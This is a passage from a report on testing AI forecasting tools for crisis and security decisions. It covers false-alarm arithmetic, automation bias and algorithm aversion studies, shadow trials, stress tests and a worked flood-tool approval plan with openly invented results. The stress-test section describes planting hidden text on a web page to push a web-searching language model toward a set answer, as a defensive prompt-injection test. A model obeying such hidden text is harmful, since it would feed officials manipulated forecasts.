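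The false alarms matter just as much as the hits. Suppose the tool raised an alarm in 5% of the 990 months without a coup, which is about 50 false alarms. Together with the eight hits that makes 58 alarms, and only 14% of them were right. In general, if the event strikes in a share *b* of country-months, the tool catches a share *h* of events and it raises false alarms in a share *f* of quiet months, the share of alarms that are right is

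*hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

With *b* = 1%, *h* = 80% and *f* = 5%, this gives 0.008/0.0575, or 14%. Halving the false alarms would raise the figure to 24%, while catching all ten coups would raise it only to 17%.

A vendor can describe the same tool in several flattering ways. It can say the tool was correct in 95% of country-months, although a tool that never raised an alarm would have been correct in 99%. It can also test the tool on equal numbers of coup months and quiet months, a common way to deal with rare events, and report that 94% of the alarms were right. That percentage would be much lower in real use, where coups occur in far fewer than half of all months. A buyer should ask how often the event occurred in the test data and recalculate the figure for the real base rate.

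Under the cost-loss rule, an alarm that is right 14% of the time can still justify a step that takes little effort, such as updating an embassy's evacuation list. An ambassador deciding whether to send staff home would need a more reliable alarm. Before the first alarm arrives, the ministry should know that it would get more than one a month and that a coup would follow about one in seven of them.

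### Results by region and severity

A tool can have a high overall hit rate and still fail in the places that need it most. Suppose a food-crisis tool is tested on 100 past crises and catches 80. Of the 100 crises, 85 happened in districts with regular surveys and market reports, and the tool caught 77 of them (91%). The other 15 happened in districts with little data, and it caught three (20%). The 95% confidence interval for that second rate is 7% to 45%, which is far below 91%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

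The true picture may be worse, because districts with poor data also have poor records of outcomes. If nobody measured a food crisis, the test counts that month as quiet, so it scores a correct alarm as false and a missed crisis as a correct prediction. The tester should mark such months as unknown and report how many each region has.

A tool may also have to work in places missing from its training data. Kapoor and Narayanan mention models that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's images and then did worse at another because of subtle differences in how the images were made. Testers can check for this problem by leaving a whole region out of the training data and testing the tool there. If a conflict model trained without West Africa fails in West Africa, an agency should not expect it to work in Central Asia merely because it did well on average elsewhere.

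A test should report results separately for each level of severity, because common, mild events dominate an average. The weather model that missed every Category 5 storm did as well as the others on everyday weather. Mixing questions with different base rates also distorts the Brier score, on which lower is better. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are about rare events that happen 5% of the time, and half are about events that happen 50% of the time. A tool that predicts every rare event perfectly but gives every other event 50% scores 0.125. A tool that gives every rare event 5% but does moderately well on the other questions scores 0.099. An agency that needed warnings of rare disasters would choose the wrong tool if it relied on this score.

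The tester should also split the results by subject. When Li and colleagues asked models about the Iran war, the models were less reliable on politics, so a good average on similar questions would mislead a minister who mainly asks about politics.

The ministry should choose which groups to compare before it sees any results. If it compares 20 groups and the tool is equally good in all of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly different at the usual 5% level. A surprising weakness found later is a reason to test the tool again on new data.

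### Events without a precedent

A backtest can include only kinds of events that have already happened. Suppose a flood tool has caught all 30 floods in its record, each caused by heavy rain. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true miss rate for such floods could still be almost 10%. The record can't be used to estimate the miss rate for floods caused by a collapsing dam, because it contains none. The tool may also not use relevant information, such as the condition of the dam.

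The closest substitute for testing a tool on an unprecedented event is to remove a whole class of events from its training data and then test it on them, as researchers did with the strongest hurricanes. A health ministry could train a tool only on data up to 2019 and then run it on data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. If the tool kept predicting a normal winter with narrow ranges, it would have failed in a way that the ministry needs to know about. If it passed, it would have coped with only one surprise, which its developers already knew about when they built it. Testing the tool live in a shadow trial removes that advantage, but gives no evidence about a new kind of event until one occurs.

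## How people come to trust a forecast too much or too little

Suppose that 10 of 100 districts are heading for a food crisis. An analyst who reads every field report identifies 7 of the 10, and a new tool flags 8. If the analyst keeps reading every report, and the two make unrelated mistakes, together they will find 9.4 on average. If the analyst reads only the reports from districts the tool flags, and still misses three in ten real crises, they will find 5.6 on average, fewer than the analyst found alone. Testing the tool by itself would not reveal this difference, because it flags 8 of the 10 in both cases.

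Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, such as a mayor evacuating a town on a false flood alarm, and errors of omission, such as an analyst skipping districts the tool did not flag. Both occur in aviation and monitoring work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Omissions are harder to notice. The mayor soon learns that the flood did not come, but the analyst may not find out what was in the reports from the skipped districts.

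Both too much and too little trust in automated systems have contributed to deadly military errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recounts that faults in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Its operators routinely defaulted to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives an example of algorithm aversion from 1988. According to the paper, the combat system of the American cruiser Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output and shot the plane down.

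### Pressure, a good record and blame

People under time pressure have less chance to look for contrary evidence, but they do not always defer to advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first unaided and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases. In the other 38, or 7% of all assessments, an expert gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Time pressure did not change that share, but it made the resulting mistakes larger. The share would be higher if only cases with wrong advice were counted, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

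A heavy workload makes it hard to check every alert. An officer who receives 60 alerts in an eight-hour shift and needs 20 minutes to compare each one with field reports can check only 24. The officer must either trust the other 36 or ignore them, so overload can lead to too much trust or too little. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors.

A tool's good record also makes people careless. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Checking a good tool is dull and seldom finds an error. If a tool errs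 in an average of one forecast in 100, someone who checks 50 forecasts has a 61% chance of finding no errors, and may well stop checking before a serious one occurs.

Blame can make deference a rational choice. Suppose that an official who overrules the tool and turns out to be wrong gets *k* times as much blame as one who follows the tool and turns out to be wrong. An official who wants only to avoid blame will overrule the tool when the probability that it is wrong exceeds

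*k*/(*k* + 1)

If *k* is 3, the threshold is 75%, so an official who thinks the tool is 70% likely to be wrong will still follow it. Teaching this official about automation bias would not help, because the official already suspects the tool is wrong. The agency would have to change how it treats people who overrule the tool for good reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the conditions that appear to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts.

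### Why people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion often begins with a visible mistake. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes a 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people who had seen an algorithm err discounted its advice even when it outperformed humans. Forecasting tools are especially likely to provoke this reaction because even good forecasts fail regularly. A perfectly calibrated tool has a 41% chance of missing at least one of its first five forecasts made with 90% confidence, so a minister who drops it after such a miss is acting on almost no evidence about its quality.

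*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that people may want perfect predictions from an algorithm and have little tolerance for its mistakes. It adds that aversion to algorithms is stronger when a decision is risky or seems subjective. Most decisions in a crisis fit both descriptions. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) says that experts often show more aversion than other people, but it also describes the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in which people follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. An agency therefore cannot assume that its staff err in only one direction.

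People are sometimes right to reject a forecast. A commander who knows of a secret ceasefire offer should discount forecasts based only on newspapers, but only on questions that the offer affects. But *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* cites a finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) that decision makers with private information weigh AI advice naively.

### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn measured how much 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, relied on AI in a military task. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and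 whether the recommendation was right.

In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. How often they did so after AI advice depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% for those with some background, and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know nothing about AI avoid it and those who know a little trust it too much. Few people scored near the top, so the fall at that end is the least certain part of the pattern.

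The study is better evidence about who listens to AI than about who listens too much, because most participants had good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser and change their answers. They were right only 53% of the time in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and they could not know that the experimenters had made about half of the recommendations wrong.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring the mistakes. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey, from 2022, who had attended university and were no older than 25. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8% of cases (95% interval 4% to 12%), compared with 18% for the civilians (15% to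 21%). These estimates adjust for age, sex, AI background and practice scores.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and civilians in 45%, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The published counts make this doubtful. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four rounds out of nine came with AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with advice. The percentage for cadets is based on 516 trials, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. There may have been many such cases, since cadets were right in 77% of the practice rounds.

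The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better supported, but its cause is unknown. West Point teaches cadets about AI and about decisions in combat, and Kahn and colleagues think this may explain the result. However, the academy also selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, after far more opportunity to see chatbots make mistakes. Background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers had controlled for whether participants were cadets or civilians. The experiment also covers only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, because no participant had a chance to act when the adviser was silent.

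### Forecasting with an overconfident assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested how a language model's help affects people's forecasts. In the study, 991 online participants forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group could consult an assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and another could consult one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both assistants ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations old, and neither could search the web. The control group had a much weaker model that gave no forecasts.

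The table shows participants' average errors, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors on each question. The last two columns show how far off each assistant was when the researchers asked it directly.

| Question | Control group | With good assistant | With overconfident assistant | Good assistant alone | Overconfident assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
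| Migrants arriving by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
| Bitcoin network's computing rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
| AI papers published | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Roubles per dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |

Overall, the good assistant cut errors by 24% compared with the control group, and the overconfident one cut them by 28%. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. The Bitcoin question distorts this comparison because many participants seem to have confused the network's computing rate, an enormous number, with the price of a bitcoin. Without that question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues chose the second analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the first, though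 their reason for leaving the question out is sensible.

For an agency that pools its analysts' forecasts, the more relevant result is the accuracy of each group's median forecast. Again without the Bitcoin question, the median's average error was 0.28 in the group with the overconfident assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 in the group with the good assistant. This is probably because taking the median already removes individual blunders, which almost any assistant can help with, but cannot remove an error that one assistant has suggested to everybody. With the Bitcoin question included, the overconfident assistant's group had the most accurate median, so the finding needs to be replicated.

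The experiment does not show that an overconfident assistant is harmless. Participants answered the main questions with single numbers, without a range or a probability, so nobody could tell whether the assistant had made them overconfident too. The experiment also had no group without AI, and Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better with no assistant.

### When the pair does worse than one of its members

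An agency also needs to know whether its analysts improve on the tool. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, mostly with AI that predates today's language models. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

(*M*<sub>1</sub> − *M*<sub>2</sub>) / *s*

where *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are the two average scores and *s* is the typical spread of scores. People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.64. But they fell short of the better of the two alone, person or AI, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

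*AutoAnalysis*, published by the same researchers in October 2026, repeated the analysis with studies of generative AI. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people working alone, but only 36% of the scores from the better of the person or the AI alone.

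So newer AI has not removed the problem, although both numbers need some caution. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison is also slightly unfair to a person and AI working together. It measures them against whichever of the two scored better alone, which an agency could not know in advance, and luck will sometimes have raised that score.

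*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the 2024 results differed sharply depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the two working together beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. One plausible reason is that people who know more than the tool can tell when to ignore it, while people who know less overrule it at the wrong times. The official Atlantic hurricane track forecasts of 2025 fit this pattern. They were mostly less accurate than those of the DeepMind model, which the forecasters could consult, though the forecasters were also aiming for consistency.

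An agency can decide whether to let analysts adjust a forecast by scoring the analysts alone, the tool alone, and the analysts with the tool on the same questions. If the tool alone does best, the analysts may be more useful on questions where the tool is weak.

### How far volunteers can stand in for ministers

Horowitz and Kahn defend studying the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to perform differently from other people. This argument is reasonable for identifying aircraft, although the results for cadets count against it. It does not extend to a minister deciding whether to close a border.

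Expertise seems to protect people only partly from wrong advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists assessed about 80% of mammograms correctly, but only 20% to 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the drop but did not prevent it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants, so studies that rely on them may understate how much a tool can help professionals.

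The incentives differ even more. Schoenegger's participants received $5 and a small chance of another $100, and the cadets got bonus points worth 0.1% of a course grade. A minister may have to explain a failure to parliament. Ministers also hear from advisers who disagree, and may see the forecast only after several people have rewritten it. These conditions could strengthen or weaken automation bias, and experiments on volunteers working alone cannot show which.

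In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). They generally trusted AI for strategic decisions, and trusted it more when its use was non-lethal, a person supervised it, and regulators, especially international ones, had oversight. But the survey measured attitudes, and officers who say they would trust a supervised system might still follow its mistakes or reject its good advice.

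The percentages from these experiments are unsuitable for a cabinet's or command post's risk assessment. The mechanisms are more likely to apply there, since wrong advice has misled cadets, radiologists and online volunteers. An agency can measure how often its own staff follow wrong forecasts by giving them a mixture of right and wrong ones in an exercise.

### Decisions to go to war

From 2022 to 2025, an Australian National University project funded by Australia's defence department studied how AI could affect a state's decision to use force. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the project's leader, Toni Erskine, describes two dangers. One is "misplaced responsibility", in which leaders treat the tool as able to take responsibility for the decision in their place. The other is "predicted permissibility", in which a forecast adds unjustified certainty to a complex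 judgment about whether a war would be legitimate.

Suppose that a tool gives an 85% chance that a neighbour will attack within a week. A leader still has to judge whether diplomacy could prevent the attack and whether a first strike would be proportionate, and can't settle either question from the forecast alone. But the forecast may dominate the discussion because it is the only precise number available. Erskine argues that neglecting those two questions would make particular wars seem more permissible and gradually weaken the international rules that restrain states.

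*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) also argues that keeping a person in charge is not enough. Governments broadly agree that people should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, as presidents Biden and Xi did in November 2024. But the person deciding may only be endorsing AI output that nobody in the room can check. The United States has 18 intelligence organizations, many of which may develop their own tools, so a president could also face several conflicting AI assessments during a crisis. Such disagreement might be useful, since it would at least show the president that the answer is uncertain.

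Erskine and Miller base part of their argument on the claim that language models predict likely symbols without seeking truth or exercising judgment. Even if this is right, the forecasts can still be accurate, and similar models now match professional forecasters on ordinary tournament questions. The concern about deference does not depend on this claim, because people can also defer too much to an accurate tool. Erskine and Miller concede that their central prediction, that AI will increasingly be used in decisions to go to war, "remains speculative", although they consider it inevitable.

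The main reply is that leaders also judge badly without AI, because they get tired and frightened and misread their opponents. Karina Vold, a philosopher who took part in the project, argues that AI could narrow the options to the most promising ones and offset emotional and physical fatigue. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that it could help leaders see that an opponent may be acting out of fear, which their own moves may have caused. They illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow. These thought experiments show how a tool could help, but they don't show that it would.

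Much depends on how a leader combines the tool's forecast with their own judgment. Suppose a leader and a tool each wrongly predict an attack in 10% of crises where none is planned, each miss 20% of real attacks, and make their errors independently.

| When the leader strikes first | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| On the leader's own judgment, or the tool's | 10% | 20% |
| If either expects an attack | 19% | 4% |
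| Only if both expect an attack | 1% | 36% |

The same tool can nearly double the number of needless wars or almost eliminate them, depending on how a leader uses it. A leader who wants to strike and treats the tool as one more justification follows the "either" rule. One who requires the tool to confirm a suspicion follows the "both" rule, and accepts more surprise attacks in exchange for fewer needless wars. In practice, the leader and the tool would draw on much of the same intelligence, so their errors would not be independent and the tool would correct fewer mistakes than the table suggests.

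Neither side has the evidence to settle the dispute. Settling it would take experiments in which experienced officials face the same simulated crisis with and without a tool that is sometimes wrong. Until then, Erskine's warning is a good reason to test whether officials defer to a tool before they use it in such discussions. Given the reply to that warning, it also makes sense to include officials working without the tool in the test.

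### Which remedies improve decisions

A remedy can reduce trust without improving decisions. Suppose a tool contradicts an officer in 100 cases and is right in 70 of them. If the officer follows it 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, the officer makes 62 correct decisions. A warning label that lowers this rate to 50% means the officer follows wrong advice 15 times instead of 24, but it also reduces the number of correct decisions to 50. A study that tested only wrong advice would make the label look successful.

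Explanations often make people trust a forecast more without helping them judge whether it is right. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Nobody can check a forecast of a coup before the date has passed, but an analyst can check the facts cited in the explanation, such as whether the president dismissed a general. A list of facts with their sources is therefore more useful than a fluent argument. *Who Does What?* found that language models wrote explanations of similar quality for opposite decisions, often in similar words.

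*AutoAnalysis* offers some evidence that explanations help, since people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave them. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, and the result does not show that explanations helped people spot wrong answers.

One way to reduce automation bias is to ask people to commit to their own estimate before they see the tool's. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* reports that such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. Asking people to consider why the AI might be wrong also worked, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), but people often found the most effective versions frustrating. A tired duty officer may click through such a step without thinking.

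Forcing functions do not always work. In an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites other work in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse. In the aircraft and tumour experiments, all participants answered before they saw any advice, and some still abandoned correct answers. An agency should still ask analysts for their own forecasts before showing them the tool's, because this at least keeps the two separate.

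There is less evidence on the effects of showing uncertainty. None of the experiments above compared decisions made from a probability or a range with decisions made from a single answer. The nearest comparison is in the aircraft task, where cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing. That is sensible, but the experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description could affect how much the cadets trusted the adviser but not how often its advice was right.

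Warnings about particular cases look more promising. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues (2025) found that cues warning against a forecast or endorsing it helped people adjust AI forecasts for outliers, according to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* In a hurricane model, a similar cue could flag storms stronger than any in the training data. The developer would have to work out which cases deserve a warning, because a cue on every forecast would soon lose its effect.

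Training may help, but the evidence is only suggestive. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did, but they weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so the difference may not be due to training. In the nine-country study, among participants with low practice scores, the accuracy of answer changes rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as knowledge of AI increased. But people with a little background in AI changed their answers more often than those with none, so a half-day introduction that shows a tool's successes might increase reliance without improving judgment. It would make sense to show staff the tool's past failures too, and then test them on forecasts that include errors.

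Some remedies aim at algorithm aversion instead. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* lists letting people choose how developers train the algorithm and describing it as accounting for individual characteristics. Such measures can get people to use a tool more, but decisions improve only if its forecasts are good enough to justify the added use. An agency that has not compared the tool's forecasts with those of its own analysts has no reason to encourage more trust or less.

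The human sign-off that some oversight laws require is the least tested of these remedies. None of the experiments compared decisions with and without one. They do show that having the final say does not prevent errors, because every cadet, civilian and pathology expert had it and some still changed a right answer to a wrong one. Being responsible for a decision could make an official more careful, but an official who expects more blame for refusing to sign than for signing could also defer to the tool. Officials need enough time, independent information and the authority to refuse. An agency can check whether they have these by counting how often they refuse and how often those refusals turn out to be right. If a tool is known to be wrong in 5% of 500 cases and nobody refused to sign, officials approved about 25 errors.

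Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than adding a check at the end. Vaccaro and colleagues compared people and AI working together with people alone, and with whichever of the two did better alone. On both comparisons, the combination had better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is again a correlation, but there is a clear reason to divide the work. If the tool forecasts the river's height and the district officer finds out which roads are open and who cannot leave without help, the officer supplies information the tool lacks and has less reason to second-guess a number that the tool estimates better.

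## Live trials, simulated crises and approval

A backtest covers events whose outcomes the tool's developers could have looked up. Later tests should involve events that have not happened yet, deliberately damaged inputs, and the officials who will have to act on the forecasts.

### Shadow trials

In a shadow trial, the tool makes real forecasts that the agency records and scores but does not act on. The agency logs each forecast with its time, the model version and the inputs. Somebody outside the project keeps a copy of the log so that nobody can later remove a bad forecast. The agency's own forecasters answer the same questions without seeing the tool's output, so that the tester can separate what the tool adds from what they already knew. The tester scores both sets of forecasts against a baseline, such as the base rate for the time of year.

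A forecast that arrives too late to use counts as missing. The tester replaces it with what the agency would have used, usually its current forecast. Leaving those days out would make a tool that tends to crash during storms look better than it is.

The forecasts cannot change the outcome because nobody acts on them, which makes the scores easy to interpret. But not acting becomes an ethical problem if the tool gives a 90% chance of a flood that the official forecasters consider unlikely. The tester should specify in the plan who will receive such a warning. A flood warning does not spoil the trial, because the forecast is already in the log and an evacuation does not affect the water level. In an epidemic, the warning may change the outcome, so the tester has to mark the case and score it separately.

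The number of events should determine the length of the trial. Suppose an agency wants 95% confidence that a tool catches at least a share *h* of floods. If the tool catches every flood in the trial, the number of floods needed is

ln(0.05) / ln(*h*)

rounded up, which gives 14 for *h* = 80% and 29 for *h* = 90%. If the tool misses one flood, the first figure rises to 22. At a gauge that floods once in five years, 14 floods would take 70 years. Twenty such gauges would supply them in three and a half years, but only if their floods were independent. If each storm floods *k* gauges and the tool's hits and misses at those gauges have a correlation of *ρ*, the tester should divide the number of floods by

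1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

With five gauges per storm and a correlation of 0.5, 42 floods give only as much information as 14 independent ones.

False alarms take much less time to measure. A tool that makes weekly forecasts for twenty gauges produces 1,040 forecasts a year, nearly all of them in quiet weeks, so one year is enough to tell whether it raises too many alarms, even if there is no flood.

Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) write in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* that most evaluations of AI weather models have covered one year or a few at best, which is short compared with the timescales on which the atmosphere varies. They recommend methods such as bootstrapping, which in a flood trial would mean drawing storms at random from the record, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score thousands of times. If the tool's lead disappears whenever one particular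 storm is left out of the draw, the lead depends on that storm.

### When the event is too rare

The foreign ministry whose 20 countries had ten coups in 50 months would need almost six years at that rate to observe 14 coups. No practical trial would be long enough to test predictions of a new war between two particular states, so a tester has to use something more common instead.

One option is a milder version of the event, such as the flood a river has every year. Another is the same kind of event in other places. Bröcker and colleagues point out that some extremes, such as tropical cyclones, are rare in any one place but more frequent worldwide. A third is a precursor, such as a border clash before a war or a jump in grain prices before a famine.

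Good forecasts of yearly floods may not carry over to a disastrous one, because a river behaves differently once it spills over its banks. Similarly, the weather model trained without strong storms failed on the strongest hurricanes. Forecasting precursors is also not enough if a tool cannot tell which of them will lead to a crisis. If one border clash in 50 leads to war, a tool that forecasts every clash correctly but cannot tell which one will spread never has grounds for putting the chance of war above 2%.

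When an agency tests a tool on smaller events, such as clashes in place of wars, it learns more from failure than from success. A tool that cannot forecast clashes is unlikely to forecast the wars that grow out of them, so the agency can reject it without waiting for a war.

Testers can also add artificial events to the data. Bröcker and colleagues warn that such data no longer have the statistical properties of real weather, and that training on them can introduce biases or make a model worse elsewhere. Testers can use a simulated flood to check whether a tool reacts to one, but a false alarm rate or calibration figure from a test full of simulated floods would be meaningless.

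### Damaging the inputs on purpose

Crises cut off data that forecasts need, as when floods wash away gauges or armies jam communications. A stress test replays past cases with damaged inputs and checks whether the tool widens its forecast range or gives no forecast. The worst result is a forecast as confident as the one the tool made with intact data.

To test how the tool handles missing sensors, the tester switches off gauges in the same pattern as real failures. River gauges often fail at high water, so removing them at random would make the test too easy. Losing the upstream gauges makes the tool's errors larger, so its forecast ranges should widen.

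Late data can be more dangerous than missing data, because some software fills the gap with the last value it received. If a river rose two metres overnight, its level would then appear unchanged. The tester can delay each feed by six, 12 and 24 hours and check whether the tool detects that its inputs are old.

Testing with planted reports matters most for conflict tools. The tester adds an invented report of an attack to a sealed copy of the news feed, then adds 20 rewritten versions of it, and records how far the probability moves each time. The 20 versions together should have little more effect than the single report. If the tool is a language model that searches the web, the tester should also plant a page with hidden text instructing the model to answer 2%. An enemy could plant hidden text too, or could flood a region with reassuring reports before attacking it.

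To test whether a tool recognizes conditions outside its training data, the tester gives it cases such as a river higher than any on record, or a country whose statistics are unlike any in that data. The tester then measures the share of these cases that the tool flags and the share of ordinary cases that it flags by mistake. The second figure matters because a tool could have an excellent record if it declined every difficult question and answered only the easy ones. When the tool declines to make a forecast, the tester should therefore score the forecast the agency would use instead.

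CSIS recommends testing military and diplomatic AI under missing information, adversarial pressure and degraded communications before use. The faults it suggests looking for include misreading an enemy's intentions, recommending force too early and becoming unstable under time pressure. SAPEA also recommends stress tests and adversarial testing for crisis tools, but as part of audits after deployment. Replaying old cases with damaged data takes few resources and endangers nobody, so there is little reason to wait until after deployment to do it. Neither kind of test can cover failures that nobody has thought of.

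### Exercises with the people who will use it

An exercise has to test whether officials decide better with the tool than without it, and whether they notice when it is wrong. According to SAPEA, crisis organizations do not consistently test human oversight under stress. The duty officers, briefers and decision makers who will use the tool should take part, working with the usual interruptions, incomplete files and deadlines. If a minister will see only a one-page summary, the exercise should include whoever writes it.

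Each participant works through disguised past cases, using the tool on a random half chosen by the organizers. The organizers also score the tool alone to see whether officials' adjustments make its forecasts worse.

The organizers then replace a few forecasts with wrong ones. Each planted error should contradict evidence in the case file, such as a 2% chance of flooding when an upstream reading shows the river rising fast. The outcome alone can't show that a probability was wrong, because a flood follows a good 10% forecast one time in ten. The errors should include both false alarms and false reassurance, since officials may catch one kind and not the other.

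The organizers should count how often officials follow the wrong forecasts, then subtract the error rate of other participants given the same cases without the tool, because some officials would have made the same mistake unaided. They should also count how often officials reject good forecasts.

The number of planted errors is hard to choose. If half the forecasts are wrong, officials will become warier than they would be at work. But if only one in 20 is wrong, an exercise with 240 assisted decisions gives officials 12 chances to catch an error. A reasonable compromise is to plant more errors than the tool really makes and treat the share that officials catch as an optimistic estimate.

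### A trial plan for a flood tool

Suppose a province wants to use a tool that estimates each Monday, for each of 40 gauges, the chance that the river will pass its danger level that week. As in the commissioner's case, acting on a warning costs $2 million and a missed flood costs $20 million, so officials act when the chance of a flood is at least 10%. Hydrologists already issue forecasts for the same gauges. The river floods at each gauge about once every two years, and a storm typically causes flooding at two or three of them.

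A two-year shadow trial should therefore include about 40 floods from 16 storms. With a correlation of 0.5 between gauges in the same storm, these provide about as much information as 23 independent floods. That is too few for precise results, but the province does not want to wait longer. It runs the stress tests in the first year and an exercise with 24 duty officers in the second. Each officer handles ten cases with the tool and ten without, and two of the tool's ten forecasts are wrong.

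The province writes down the marks before the trial starts and gives them to a reviewer outside the project. The last column of the table contains invented results.

| Test | Needed for approval | Needed for limited use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of actions and missed floods, compared with the hydrologists | At least 10% lower | No higher | 21% lower |
| Floods caught, compared with the hydrologists | More, with less than a 5% probability of so large a gap by chance | No fewer | 34 against 28, with an 11% probability |
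| 90% ranges with upstream gauges off | Contain at least 85% of outcomes | The same, or an automatic block on the forecast | Contain 62%; block added |
| False gauge readings | Tool flags at least 17 of 20 | Tool flags at least 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Average cost per case for officers with the tool | Lower than officers alone and the tool alone | Lower than officers alone | $1.3 million; officers alone $1.5 million, tool alone $1.2 million |
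| Extra mistakes when the forecast is wrong | At most 5 percentage points | At most 20 points | 19 points |

Over the whole trial, the tool caught 34 of 40 floods and raised 150 false alarms, at a total cost of $488 million. The hydrologists caught 28 and raised 160, at a total cost of $616 million. The tool caught eight floods that the hydrologists missed, and they caught two that it missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 11% of the time, and allowing for floods that share a storm would raise that figure.

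In the exercise, officers using the tool chose wrongly in 16 of the 48 decisions with a planted error, compared with 7 of 48 for officers who had the same cases without the tool. The difference of 19 percentage points is just under the 20-point limit, so the tool passes, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 35 points, and the tool might fail a second exercise. The province could have required the whole interval to be below 20 points, but that would have taken many more officers.

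The province approves a tool that meets every mark in the second column and rejects one that misses any mark in the third. This one falls in between, so the province approves it for limited use. Officials may use its warnings to place boats and sandbags and to alert volunteers, all of which they can reverse. They may not use a low forecast to cancel an alert, because the exercise showed that a falsely low forecast could mislead them. Hydrologists must record their own forecast before opening the tool's, and the software withholds its forecast when the upstream gauges send no data. The approval expires after two flood seasons.

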